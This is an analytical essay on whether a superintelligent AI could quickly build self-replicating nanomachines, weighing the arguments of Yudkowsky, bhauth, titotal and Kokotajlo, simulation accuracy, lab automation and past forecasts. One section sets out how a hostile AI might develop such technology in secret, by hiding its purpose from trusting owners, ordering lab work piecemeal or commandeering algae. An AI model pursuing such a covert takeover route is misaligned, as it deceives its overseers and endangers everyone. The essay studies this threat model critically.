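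Yudkowsky and bhauth also disagree about why no animal has diamond bones. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution merely lacked three lucky mutations. According to bhauth, the body can dissolve the ingredients of bone in water, carry them to where they are needed and later dissolve the bone again, but building diamond requires fragments so reactive that an enzyme could neither make them nor survive them. A reader objected that enzymes join carbon atoms all the time. The reply was that each carbon atom inside diamond is attached to four others, and the fourth is exceptionally hard to add under mild conditions. The reader then agreed that it would be very hard, but still thought a few routes might exist. Yudkowsky's suggestion therefore looks much too optimistic. The rotating wheel is also a weaker example than he thought, since bhauth lists several more families of proteins that use rotation.

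An attacker may not need great strength, though Yudkowsky thinks tiny hard machines could tear through human cells and the white blood cells that defend them. Soft-bodied parasites already get into flesh, and a toxin works equally well whatever its carrier is made of. Strong materials would be more useful for surviving heat, drought and sunlight, or for the precise positioning that mechanosynthesis requires.

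### What weak bonds are good for

Weak bonds also let an enzyme hold a molecule, change shape as the reaction proceeds, and then let go. If the bonds were covalent, the enzyme would have to break them to release the molecule, which is the trouble that simulated diamond tools had with their carbon dimers. Weak bonds make repair easier too. Some proteins that unfold when heated refold as they cool. A cell can also cut a damaged protein into amino acids and reuse them, while there is no known gentle way to take diamond apart atom by atom.

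In *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023), bhauth argues that any microscopic replicator would have to be much like a cell. It must pick out particular molecules from a mixture, which requires flexible tools resembling enzymes, and those tools need water. Without a liquid, the machine's internal parts would stick together, and a vacuum inside it would leak whenever it took in material. But in water at ordinary temperatures, flexible tools shake too much for a mechanical arm to position them accurately. A design that meets these constraints would use enzymes, water and ribosomes, making the arm "a redundant side system to enzymatic life".

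Readers found two weaknesses in the argument. Each step rules out only one way of solving a problem, so a design that changed several things at once might avoid all the difficulties. For example, it might bring in energy as electricity or mechanical motion, which can enter a sealed chamber more easily than fuel molecules can. Another reader asked what was wrong with the carbon-placing tools that researchers had already simulated, which don't resemble enzymes.

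CBN's experiments have since shown that controlled chemistry doesn't always need something like an enzyme, because its tools add carbon to silicon without enzyme-like flexibility. But the tools work in a high vacuum, as bhauth said they would have to, and nobody has shown how to fit such a vacuum inside a machine the size of a bacterium.

### Competing with bacteria

Being small helps a replicator grow quickly. *The industrial explosion*, an essay about economies run by robots, cites bacteria as evidence and explains that a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in material faster. But even bacteria soon run out of food, so a short doubling time in a laboratory or in theory is very weak evidence of how far a replicator could spread in the wild.

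A nanobot that lived off its surroundings would need energy and materials, as bacteria do, and would face the same energy limits. Iron is more common than most elements, but bhauth notes that a shortage of it often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. A machine made of carbon might need less iron, but it would still have to compete for every other element in its design with organisms that have had more than three billion years to evolve ways of finding them.

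This is a good reason to doubt that a designed replicator would win easily, but it doesn't prove it would lose. Evolution has left some room for improvement. bhauth considers several of the cell's central chemical pathways optimal, but the same post proposes a more efficient way of capturing carbon dioxide than the natural one. A reader of *Re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* added that an organism can be as good as physics allows at some combination of tasks and still lose to a competitor with a different combination.

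A machine that replicates poorly could still be a useful factory. A reader of *Grey goo is unlikely* suggested using living cells for rapid growth and rigid machinery for products that cells can't make. The machinery would then not need to survive in the open.

### Designing with biology's own parts

While mechanosynthesis has advanced slowly, researchers have become much better at designing things from the cell's own molecules. This would not surprise Drexler. A reader notes in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* that Drexler's first paper on the subject proposed starting with protein engineering, and that he has often written approvingly about DNA-based nanotechnology.

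The best-known technique of that kind is DNA origami. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at the California Institute of Technology, folded a long strand of DNA into stars, squares and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across, using some 200 short strands to pin the folds in place. Other groups have since built boxes with lids and simple moving devices, often called DNA robots. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* presents this work as one of the more promising alternatives to diamondoid. DNA origami objects assemble themselves by the billion, with parts in planned positions a few nanometres apart. But they don't copy themselves, and people have to supply the strands.

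AI has had its greatest success with proteins. David Baker, who designed new proteins by computer, and the leaders of the AlphaFold project shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *AI-Designed Phages*, an article on AI and genomes, describes AI models as exceptionally good at designing proteins, including enzymes that move as they work. This makes the first step of Yudkowsky's 2022 story, in which an AI orders proteins of its own design, considerably more believable than it was when he began telling it. But the same article explains that a protein is easier to design than an organism because it is a single chain that works more or less by itself. Even the simplest genome has several genes that must work together, and one mutation is often enough to ruin it.

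*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, very simple viruses that infect only bacteria. They used a well-studied natural phage as a template. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they had nearly 300 of the designs synthesised, and 16 produced working viruses that could kill *E. coli*. A mixture of the new phages also cleared strains that had become resistant to the natural phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

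Another Stanford group had already redesigned this phage in 2012 by separating its overlapping genes, and it still worked. Asimov Press's *AI-Designed Phages* describes the new result as different because the AI produced working genomes that humans could not have reached by reasoning. The result is strong evidence that AI can design a functioning biological system without anyone understanding exactly why it functions.

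The designed phage is much weaker evidence about replicators. A phage relies on a bacterium for nearly all the work of copying itself. The template phage has only 11 genes, while the simplified cell that the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2016 has 473, about a third of which had no known function when the institute published it. CAS points out that the number of designs researchers must build and test rises steeply as genomes get longer. Even in this easy case, around 95 per cent of the designs failed, and a laboratory can tolerate that more easily than an AI working in secret.

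The work also raised concerns about misuse. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains* (2026) quotes experts who think nobody should use such models to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. They recommend leaving sensitive viral sequences out of the training data.

### Mirror life

Mainstream scientists do regard one kind of artificial replicator, mirror bacteria, as a grave danger to life on Earth. These would be made of biological molecules rather than diamond. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

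In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose proteins and DNA would be mirror images of the natural forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by how molecules fit together, and a mirror bacterium's molecules might fit so badly that people, animals and plants could not defend themselves. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have the same difficulty. Most natural food would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists thought these might be enough for it to spread. They expected that creating one would take at least a decade. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave it up, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as outsiders' alarmism.

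The response to warnings about mirror life has been unusually favourable. Spektrum's *Spiegelbakterien bergen beispiellose Risiken* took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has taken up the issue. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should be. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the Venter Institute, told *Nature* that year that almost everyone agrees creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea".

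Despite that agreement, prevention is not simple. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that individual mirror molecules are harmless to study and could lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide at what point useful research comes too close to a living organism. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a proposed method of detecting such an organism if one appeared.

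The blogger bhauth wasn't very worried about mirror life, but saw no benefit in making it. When a reader asked whether it showed that evolution had left whole regions of possible design unexplored, bhauth answered that a mirror organism would be no more capable or efficient than an ordinary one, though it might be harder for immune systems to deal with. The danger is still an inference, since there is no mirror bacterium to test.

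Scientists can nevertheless say more about a mirror bacterium than about a diamondoid replicator. Mirror-image molecules follow the same chemistry for practical purposes, so a complete mirror cell supplied with mirror-image nutrients should work as well as the natural cell. A diamondoid replicator has no natural counterpart, so scientists have to calculate every part of its performance.

Mirror life also suggests that both sides of the argument about materials have focused on the wrong property. Yudkowsky emphasises that machines could be much stronger than cells, and bhauth replies that they would be no more efficient. A mirror bacterium would be neither stronger nor more efficient, but it might still be catastrophic because other organisms have no defences against it. Similarly, invasive species often succeed because they have left their natural enemies behind. Nanobots might therefore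 be dangerous even if they could never outperform bacteria.

### Does engineered biology count as nanotechnology?

Designed biology is small enough to count as nanotechnology. According to American Scientist's review of his book *Soft Machines*, Jones's classification of the field includes "bionanotechnology", which reuses parts taken from living things, and "biomimetic" nanotechnology, which copies nature's methods with a chemist's materials. He puts Drexler's mechanosynthesis in a separate category, "radical nanotechnology". By this classification, biologists have been doing nanotechnology for decades.

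It is a mistake to use evidence for one kind to support another. Bacteria show that a replicator can exist, but not that a machine can build with diamond, double every hour on sunlight and air, or manufacture computers. Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario requires all of these abilities or something equivalent. The table lists the cases separately.

| | Does it exist? | Could it live in the open? | Could immune systems fight it? | Could it replace human industry? |
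|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bacterium | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Mirror bacterium | No | Probably | Perhaps not | No |
| Diamondoid replicator | No | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if its advocates are right |

When someone in the LessWrong discussion suggested that Yudkowsky talk about engineered pandemics instead of nanomachines, he replied that pandemics could not replace nanomachines in his argument, because a pandemic would not give the AI its own manufacturing. He proposed that a superintelligence could take over algae, which are already solar-powered, self-copying factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and alter them to build enough computing hardware to run itself.

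This version avoids most of the objections to diamond, and brains offer some encouragement because they are computers that grow from food. But nobody knows how to run a trained AI model on anything that grows. Algae and designed phages don't show that something like modern chips can be produced without giant supply chains or years of slow, expensive experiments, and a reader of *Re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* complained that this is precisely the step for which people want evidence.

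Counting engineered biology as nanotechnology therefore makes the scenario's first condition more likely to be met, but makes the last one, that the AI can manage without people, less likely. In the earlier made-up example, each of the six conditions had a 70 per cent chance, which gave the whole plan about a 12 per cent chance. If cells make the first condition certain, the figure rises to 17 per cent. But if an AI that relies on altered cells also has only a 10 per cent chance of managing without people, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore the last condition, and a dangerous organism might be enough.

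## Whether AI could develop the technology quickly

Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, laboratories can arrange 18 carbon atoms in a flat pattern. At that pace, diamondoid replicators would be centuries away. But Yudkowsky's scenario involves a superintelligence, which could probably run many copies of itself at once, so the pace of a few small human teams is a bad guide to how fast it would work. The dispute about speed is mostly about whether the research has been held back by a shortage of thought, which AI could supply in enormous amounts, or by a shortage of something else.

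### Sixty years or a few

In September 2023, a computational physicist writing as titotal guessed in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that diamondoid nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the pace of research then, if anyone ever built them. Enthusiasts' earlier forecasts had been badly wrong. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected it by 2010.

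Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, replied under the post. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not develop the technology within our lifetimes, but he thought the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop it in a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he added, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

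Kokotajlo started from an extreme case, a galactic empire of superintelligences with a million years to work on the problem. Both agreed that the empire would almost certainly build the machine if it was possible at all. They disagreed about whether it was possible, and about how much smaller an effort would be enough.

| Question | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | 0–10% | About 80% |
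| Is an impressive replicator possible in any material? | Above 95% | 95% |
| Will something like a very powerful nanofactory appear? | Probably not within a few years | About 50% |
| Will it consist of diamondoid? | No figure given | About 5% |

All these numbers are guesses. Kokotajlo said he had made up the 50 per cent figure and suspected titotal had done the same. Titotal had already described the other column as the personal guesses of someone who doesn't do experiments.

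The widest gap, over diamondoid, matters less than it seems, because neither titotal nor Kokotajlo expected an AI to build Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria". titotal's figure is low because one unworkable step would ruin the whole process, and simulations had already found problems, such as tools sticking together. Kokotajlo was much more hopeful about the physics, but he thought that even if diamondoid was the best material in theory, it would probably take far more work than another material that was good enough.

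They also agree less than the second row suggests, because they had different machines in mind. Kokotajlo meant one dramatically more capable and programmable than ordinary life. titotal meant anything self-replicating that was more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and had "no idea" how far beyond them a machine could go. Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that without stiff materials, parts would drift into place, each step would succeed only some of the time, and the machine would need a whole system for repair and recycling, much as a cell does. Designing such a machine might be no easier than designing one made of stiff materials.

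They differed most over how long the work would take. The 60-year figure doesn't settle this, because titotal was describing the existing rate of research. The post's discussion of AI mostly covered the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. When asked about a million cooperating superintelligences, titotal still guessed they would fail to develop the technology in a few years.

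Kokotajlo also argued that one failed design is very little evidence about what superintelligences could invent. Someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane. This is a good reply to anyone who considers the Nottingham group's trouble with diamond conclusive. However, people in the nineteenth century could see birds fly. Bacteria similarly provide some evidence that a replicator could be built, but no organism makes computer chips out of air.

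The post is also slightly out of date. It says that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and suggests that researchers might have produced something useful if they had also studied silicon. CBN has since placed carbon pairs on silicon hundreds of times.

### Ideas, computation and experiments

Kokotajlo divided the work into genius, computation and experiments. He expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of good ideas, but was unsure whether they would run short of computing power or of experimental data. titotal expected experiments to hold the AIs back. An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but people in a laboratory have to order parts, prepare samples, repair equipment and work out what went wrong in the last experiment.

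A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the job really would take 60 years, and AI makes all the thinking and computing instantaneous. Only the time spent on experiments is left:

| Share of the 60 years spent on experiments | At present speed | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
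| 90% | 54 years | 5 years | 6 months |

Unlimited intelligence alone would not finish the project within a few years in any of these cases. Making experiments 100 times faster would cut the project to months, even if experiments were nearly all of the work. The first column is probably too pessimistic, because very few people were working on the problem in 2023, and a better-funded project could run many experiments at the same time. But some experiments depend on the results of others, so they could not all run at once even with more microscopes.

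An AI could also save time by doing fewer experiments. It wouldn't need to test a reaction in a laboratory if a computer could reliably predict the result, so how much laboratory work it would need depends on how good simulation can get.

### The cost of an exact answer

Physicists have known the basic equations of chemistry since the 1920s, but the equations are hard to solve. Electrons repel one another, so a computer can't work out what each one does separately and then add up the results.

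The exact method is called full configuration interaction. It starts with a fixed set of places that electrons can occupy, each with room for one. The computer considers every way of distributing the electrons among these places. The true state is a mixture of all the arrangements, so the computer must find out how much each one contributes. If there are n places and k electrons, the number of arrangements is

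n! / (k! × (n − k)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Two electrons in four places can be arranged in only six ways, but the number soon becomes enormous.

*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports a record calculation for a single magnesium atom. Its 12 electrons could be arranged among 100 places in about 10¹⁵ ways. The team found a way to compress the data heavily but still needed 457 terabytes of memory and 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. An earlier record, described in *Go Green* (2024), was for propane, which has eleven atoms. That calculation took 113.6 hours on 256 nodes, with very few places for the electrons.

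Two magnesium atoms treated in the same way would have 24 electrons in 200 places, which gives about 6 × 10³⁰ arrangements, or six thousand trillion times as many as for one atom. Faster computers would help little, because even if the magnesium team could handle a thousand times as many arrangements, it could add only about four electrons without adding places, and a single carbon atom has six.

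A designer doesn't need to calculate a whole replicator exactly. A chemical bond depends mostly on the atoms close to it, so the designer can study the few dozen atoms involved in each reaction and use approximations. Exact calculation is impractical for a replicator of 70 million atoms, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that, but this is a weak argument against designing nanomachines by computer. The accuracy of the approximations matters much more.

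### What approximations can do

Most chemists use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the list of arrangements with the density of electrons at each point in space. DFT accounts for more than 90 per cent of quantum chemistry calculations, according to *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (Husistein and Reiher, 2026). The work grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

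DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons affect one another. Chemists instead choose from hundreds of approximations. Husistein and Reiher write that chemists develop a "gut feeling" for which ones to trust in which calculations. More accurate methods exist, but *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes them as still requiring too much computation for routine simulations of large systems in motion.

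AI has improved on the human-designed formulas. Luise, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft trained a functional called Skala on about 400,000 very accurate energy differences (*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, 2025). Its average error on a broad set of standard tests is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than the error of the best formulas in the class above it, which takes more computation. Chemists generally want an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole to predict experiments reliably.

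The gap between 2.8 and 1 has a large effect on predicted reaction speeds because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of about 5, while an error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of more than 100. Skala should keep improving as Microsoft adds data. But it was trained mainly on molecules in their lowest energy state, and *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests it on excited molecules, warns that users must check such functionals carefully when applying them beyond what they were trained on.

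Other AI models don't calculate electrons. They estimate the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, after being trained on a huge number of DFT results. *UMA* (2025) presents a family of these models for molecules, catalysts and solid materials, whose training data included half a billion structures. Husistein and Reiher timed several such models on naphthalene, a molecule of 18 atoms. On a desktop processor, one step of a DFT calculation took 29 seconds and the fastest model took 0.03 seconds. Husistein and Reiher expect such models to replace DFT as the standard tool in less than a decade.

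AI can increasingly run the simulations as well. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) described a group of AI agents that carries out complex materials simulations from start to finish. A superintelligence could presumably run a vast number of such simulations and would probably invent better methods.

### Errors in a design nobody has tested

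Developers have mostly checked the accuracy of these fast models against other DFT calculations. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) instead compared six models with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two models failed on more than 85 per cent of the simulations. Two others completed every one, but even the best models' errors in density exceeded the 2 to 3 per cent acceptable in practical work. The failures came without clear warning, and a simulation that began with small errors could still become unstable.

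UMA, which Mannan and colleagues tested separately, was stable but poor at predicting stiffness. Its predictions of how strongly minerals resist stretching were wrong by 79 per cent on average. A molecular arm needs stiffness to stay on target. If a designer relied on a prediction of 10 newtons per metre that was 79 per cent too high, the arm would miss by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in 4,000 operations, instead of the expected once in a million. Minerals are a hard test, however, and physicists have already measured the stiffness of diamond, so nobody needs UMA for that. The danger is greater with a material that nobody has made, because there are no measurements to use instead.

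Some known weaknesses are more relevant to mechanosynthesis, in which a tool stretches and breaks bonds at a surface. Husistein and Reiher report that several models have trouble with surfaces because they were trained mostly on data from the insides of solids, and that some are inaccurate for pairs of atoms away from their normal bonding distance. Most of the models also give no estimate of uncertainty, so a designer may not know which predictions to distrust.

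A careful designer could leave a safety margin for errors in the simulation. If the unwanted reaction's calculated barrier is 20 kilocalories per mole higher than the wanted one's, then even with an error of 8, the unwanted reaction will happen less than once in 500 million operations at room temperature. This is a strong argument that simulations don't have to be nearly perfect to be reliable enough to use. But every important step would need such a margin, and some useful reactions, such as CBN's placing of carbon pairs on silicon, don't have one.

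Small uncertainties in a design also add up. If it depends on 200 independent predictions that are each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them are right is only about 13 per cent, and on average two will be wrong. Engineers normally find the wrong ones by building and testing the design, and a few rounds of testing might be enough here too. Without testing, the predictions would have to be far more reliable, and they would still cover only the problems that someone thought to calculate.

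Designing something is also different from finding a way to make it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven AI models on finding new insulating materials that would carry heat out of computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked stable in calculations, and the best model averaged four per run. Only one of these candidates had a plausible route for making it.

### Theorems and test tubes

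AI's record in 2026 is much stronger in mathematics than in the laboratory. AI systems have proved major theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, some with proofs that a computer can check. *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 机器之心, also cites Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's creators, who thinks AI should now move into the laboratory.

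The main difference is that proofs are easier to check than chemical predictions. An AI can try thousands of wrong proofs in private and use a program to identify a correct one easily. Testing a chemical prediction takes a sample, an instrument and time. The reporter Peter Hall makes this comparison in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, which describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many heavy users of AI, but the pattern matches titotal's prediction.

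Laboratories are becoming more automated, though. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the results, and an AI chooses what to try next. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the lab alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely. The A-Lab's best-known paper, from 2023, reported dozens of new materials made within days, but the robots had produced results faster than people could verify them. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

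*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes a visit to the biology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots have replaced the lab benches and an AI model has written entries in the lab notebook. Another Chinese-language report, *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (DeepTech深科技, 2026), describes work in November by a University of Toronto team whose AI built a virtual copy of a laboratory by itself and then completed a real chemistry experiment. The eventual aim is for a scientist to name a subject and for the AI to work out what equipment is missing, plan the robots' movements and run the experiment.

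A hundredfold speed-up would cut the 60-year project to months, as in the last column of the table. But the A-Lab bakes powders, which suits robots because each trial resembles the one before. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories could still do only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and could be prohibitively expensive. For work with single atoms, the best comparison is Oak Ridge's AI-controlled microscope, which still needs more than a minute for each move.

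Building a new automated laboratory also takes time. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026) counts 50 "self-driving" laboratories at the University of Toronto and more than 100 researchers worldwide. Three years into a seven-year grant, the consortium describes itself as "still in the build phase", although it has already found new catalysts and particles for delivering drugs. Kokotajlo thought superintelligences with plenty of human help might build a specialised laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. The superintelligences would plan better than the consortium but would still have to wait for suppliers and builders.

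### When AI might outperform experts

In 2023 Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal called this a "very wild claim" and pointed to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of only a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Kokotajlo's date looks much more reasonable now.

He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather have only that AI than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

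A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced the forecast more than any other single factor. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. The forecasters calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, in even their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent.

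The forecast deserves some caution because it can change so much in three months. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's central date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent.

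Other people's views have shifted in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The round-up also has a section on the many sceptics.

If these forecasts are right, the world may soon have more scientific talent than it can use. But they are mostly about work that people do at a computer. An AI that outperforms every chemist at designing an experiment still needs someone or something to carry it out. None of the forecasts includes a date for a nanofactory. In a comment on titotal's post, Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of material on nanotechnology risks, expected molecular nanotechnology to arrive relatively late even if AI had greatly accelerated research, though he added that this might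 still be soon if everything was happening fast.

### Could an AI do the work in secret?

titotal thought a hostile AI would face a dilemma. If it relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at human speed and take too long. To do without them, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years. The AI couldn't use nanotechnology to escape this problem because it wouldn't have any yet.

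Kokotajlo replied that relying on human hands would not necessarily limit the work to a human pace, because people could simply carry out instructions while the AI did all the planning and interpretation. This would save a great deal of time, but technicians would still take just as long to cool a microscope to 4 K.

For a secret project, the number of successive rounds of testing matters a lot. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the AI orders samples from commercial laboratories and each round takes two weeks. If its plan needs five inventions, one after another, and each takes ten rounds, it will finish in about two years. If each takes a hundred rounds, it will need about 19 years. The AI could reduce the number of rounds by trying more designs in each, but then it would have to place more orders, spend more money and involve more people.

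The first stage of Yudkowsky's 2022 story, the mail-order proteins, suits this approach best. The later stages are harder to hide if they require anything like CBN's expensive, specially built equipment. Renting a laboratory may become easier. On 1 December, Newsroom America (2026) carried Amazon's announcement that it would spend up to $100 million on work with Lila Sciences' AI-run robotic laboratories. But the operator of a robotic laboratory has a record of every experiment and could check it for strange requests.

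Kokotajlo was picturing superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", not a covert project, which he thought would be significantly harder and would get less done. titotal objected that somebody in that nation would warn the rest of the world.

That objection assumes that the servants know what they are working on. An AI might only have to hide its purpose, because many people would be glad to help build a nanofactory. Canada's government openly backed CBN's research, for example. An AI that its owners trusted could propose a similar project, promise new medicines and cheap solar panels, and ask for the best equipment available. It would have thousands of willing workers and no need to hurry. But governments and rival companies could watch the technology develop and start preparing defences before the AI was ready to attack.

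An AI would have its best chance of developing nanobots quickly if a whole country were working for it, but it would then have less use for them. titotal made a similar point about AIs that could keep an entire nation from talking, asking "why the hell would they need nanotech?" if they had that kind of control over people.

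## Forecasts, surveys and official assessments

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology have been predicting its arrival for forty years, and the predicted dates keep passing without it. In 2008 a group of people who study catastrophic risks ranked nanotechnology weapons equal with superintelligent AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Most large surveys since then haven't asked about nanotechnology, and the main official lists of dangers from AI have no entry for it. Attention has moved elsewhere, although nobody has proved that molecular nanotechnology can't work.

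### Forty years of missed dates

Drexler disliked giving dates. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what molecular nanotechnology might achieve by 2010 if it had the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how quickly a research programme would get past a series of obstacles. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications.

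His other forecasts looked further ahead. According to the 2022 retrospective *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler predicted assemblers within 30 years in *Engines of Creation*. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it came out, took Drexler's estimate to be under fifty years, or by 2036. In a 1993 forecast for *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Drexler expected "remarkable results around 2015", with devices the size of molecules and a million supercomputers that would fit in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could perhaps match a few of the leading supercomputers of 1993.

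In 2005, Kurzweil thought the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology was 2025, with medical robots among its first uses. The Foresight Institute, which exists largely to promote the technology, quotes this forecast and wonders whether the technology will always seem about 20 years away. The forecasts below looked 18 years ahead on average.

| Forecaster | Year made | What was expected | Years ahead |
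|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* | 1986 | Assemblers by about 2016 | 30 |
| Drexler, to the US Senate | 1992 | Large-scale applications possible by 2007 | 15 |
| Drexler, in *Wired* | 1993 | Molecular-sized devices around 2015 | 22 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | 11 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology in 2025 | 20 |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Possible within a decade, if well funded | 10 |

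The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan for commercial nanofactories by 2030 still has a few years to run, but the collaboration has stopped work.

This record is good evidence that the enthusiasts underestimated the difficulty of the work, but weaker evidence about the machines themselves, because some of the forecasts assumed money and agreement that never came. The retrospective's author, a sympathetic observer, once believed that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if people had had credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it. After reading about the Manhattan Project and watching the world respond to COVID, the author came to doubt that fear and money would have been enough.

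Sceptics have made mistakes too. Moriarty thought in 2004 that even the most basic reactions were close to impossible in practice, and CBN has since carried out a reaction of that general type hundreds of times. But the enthusiasts' errors were larger, and nearly all were on the side of optimism. Their estimates of how long the remaining steps would take, for humans or for an AI, are probably too short.

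### Yudkowsky's guess of 2010

In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The Guardian has reported that he predicted humanity's destruction by that year, but he put no date on extinction. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, describes his position more accurately. Yudkowsky thought that transformative nanotechnology would probably emerge suddenly and soon, and that human extinction would follow by default. He hoped to prevent this by building a safe superintelligence first.

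The Guardian's version is therefore wrong, but it isn't a wild distortion. Yudkowsky reportedly also said in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology had a better than 70 per cent chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015, and that by default it would kill everyone. A reader at the time would have concluded that he expected a catastrophe fairly soon after those dates unless his own plan worked.

Garfinkel brings up the episode because he thinks people defer too readily to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. In Yudkowsky's defense, he was about 20 at the time, and his website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. That is a reasonable request, but he still expects nanotechnology to come quickly to a sufficiently intelligent designer. In 1999 he wrongly thought human engineers were already close. This error should lower confidence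 in his sense of how hard the problem is, but not by much, since his later scenario replaces the engineers with a superintelligence.

### The 2008 survey and its successors

The best-known survey to ask about nanotechnology directly took place at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom circulated a questionnaire among the participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of different kinds of disaster before 2100. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) gives the median answer to each question, the one in the middle when all the answers are in order of size:

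| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
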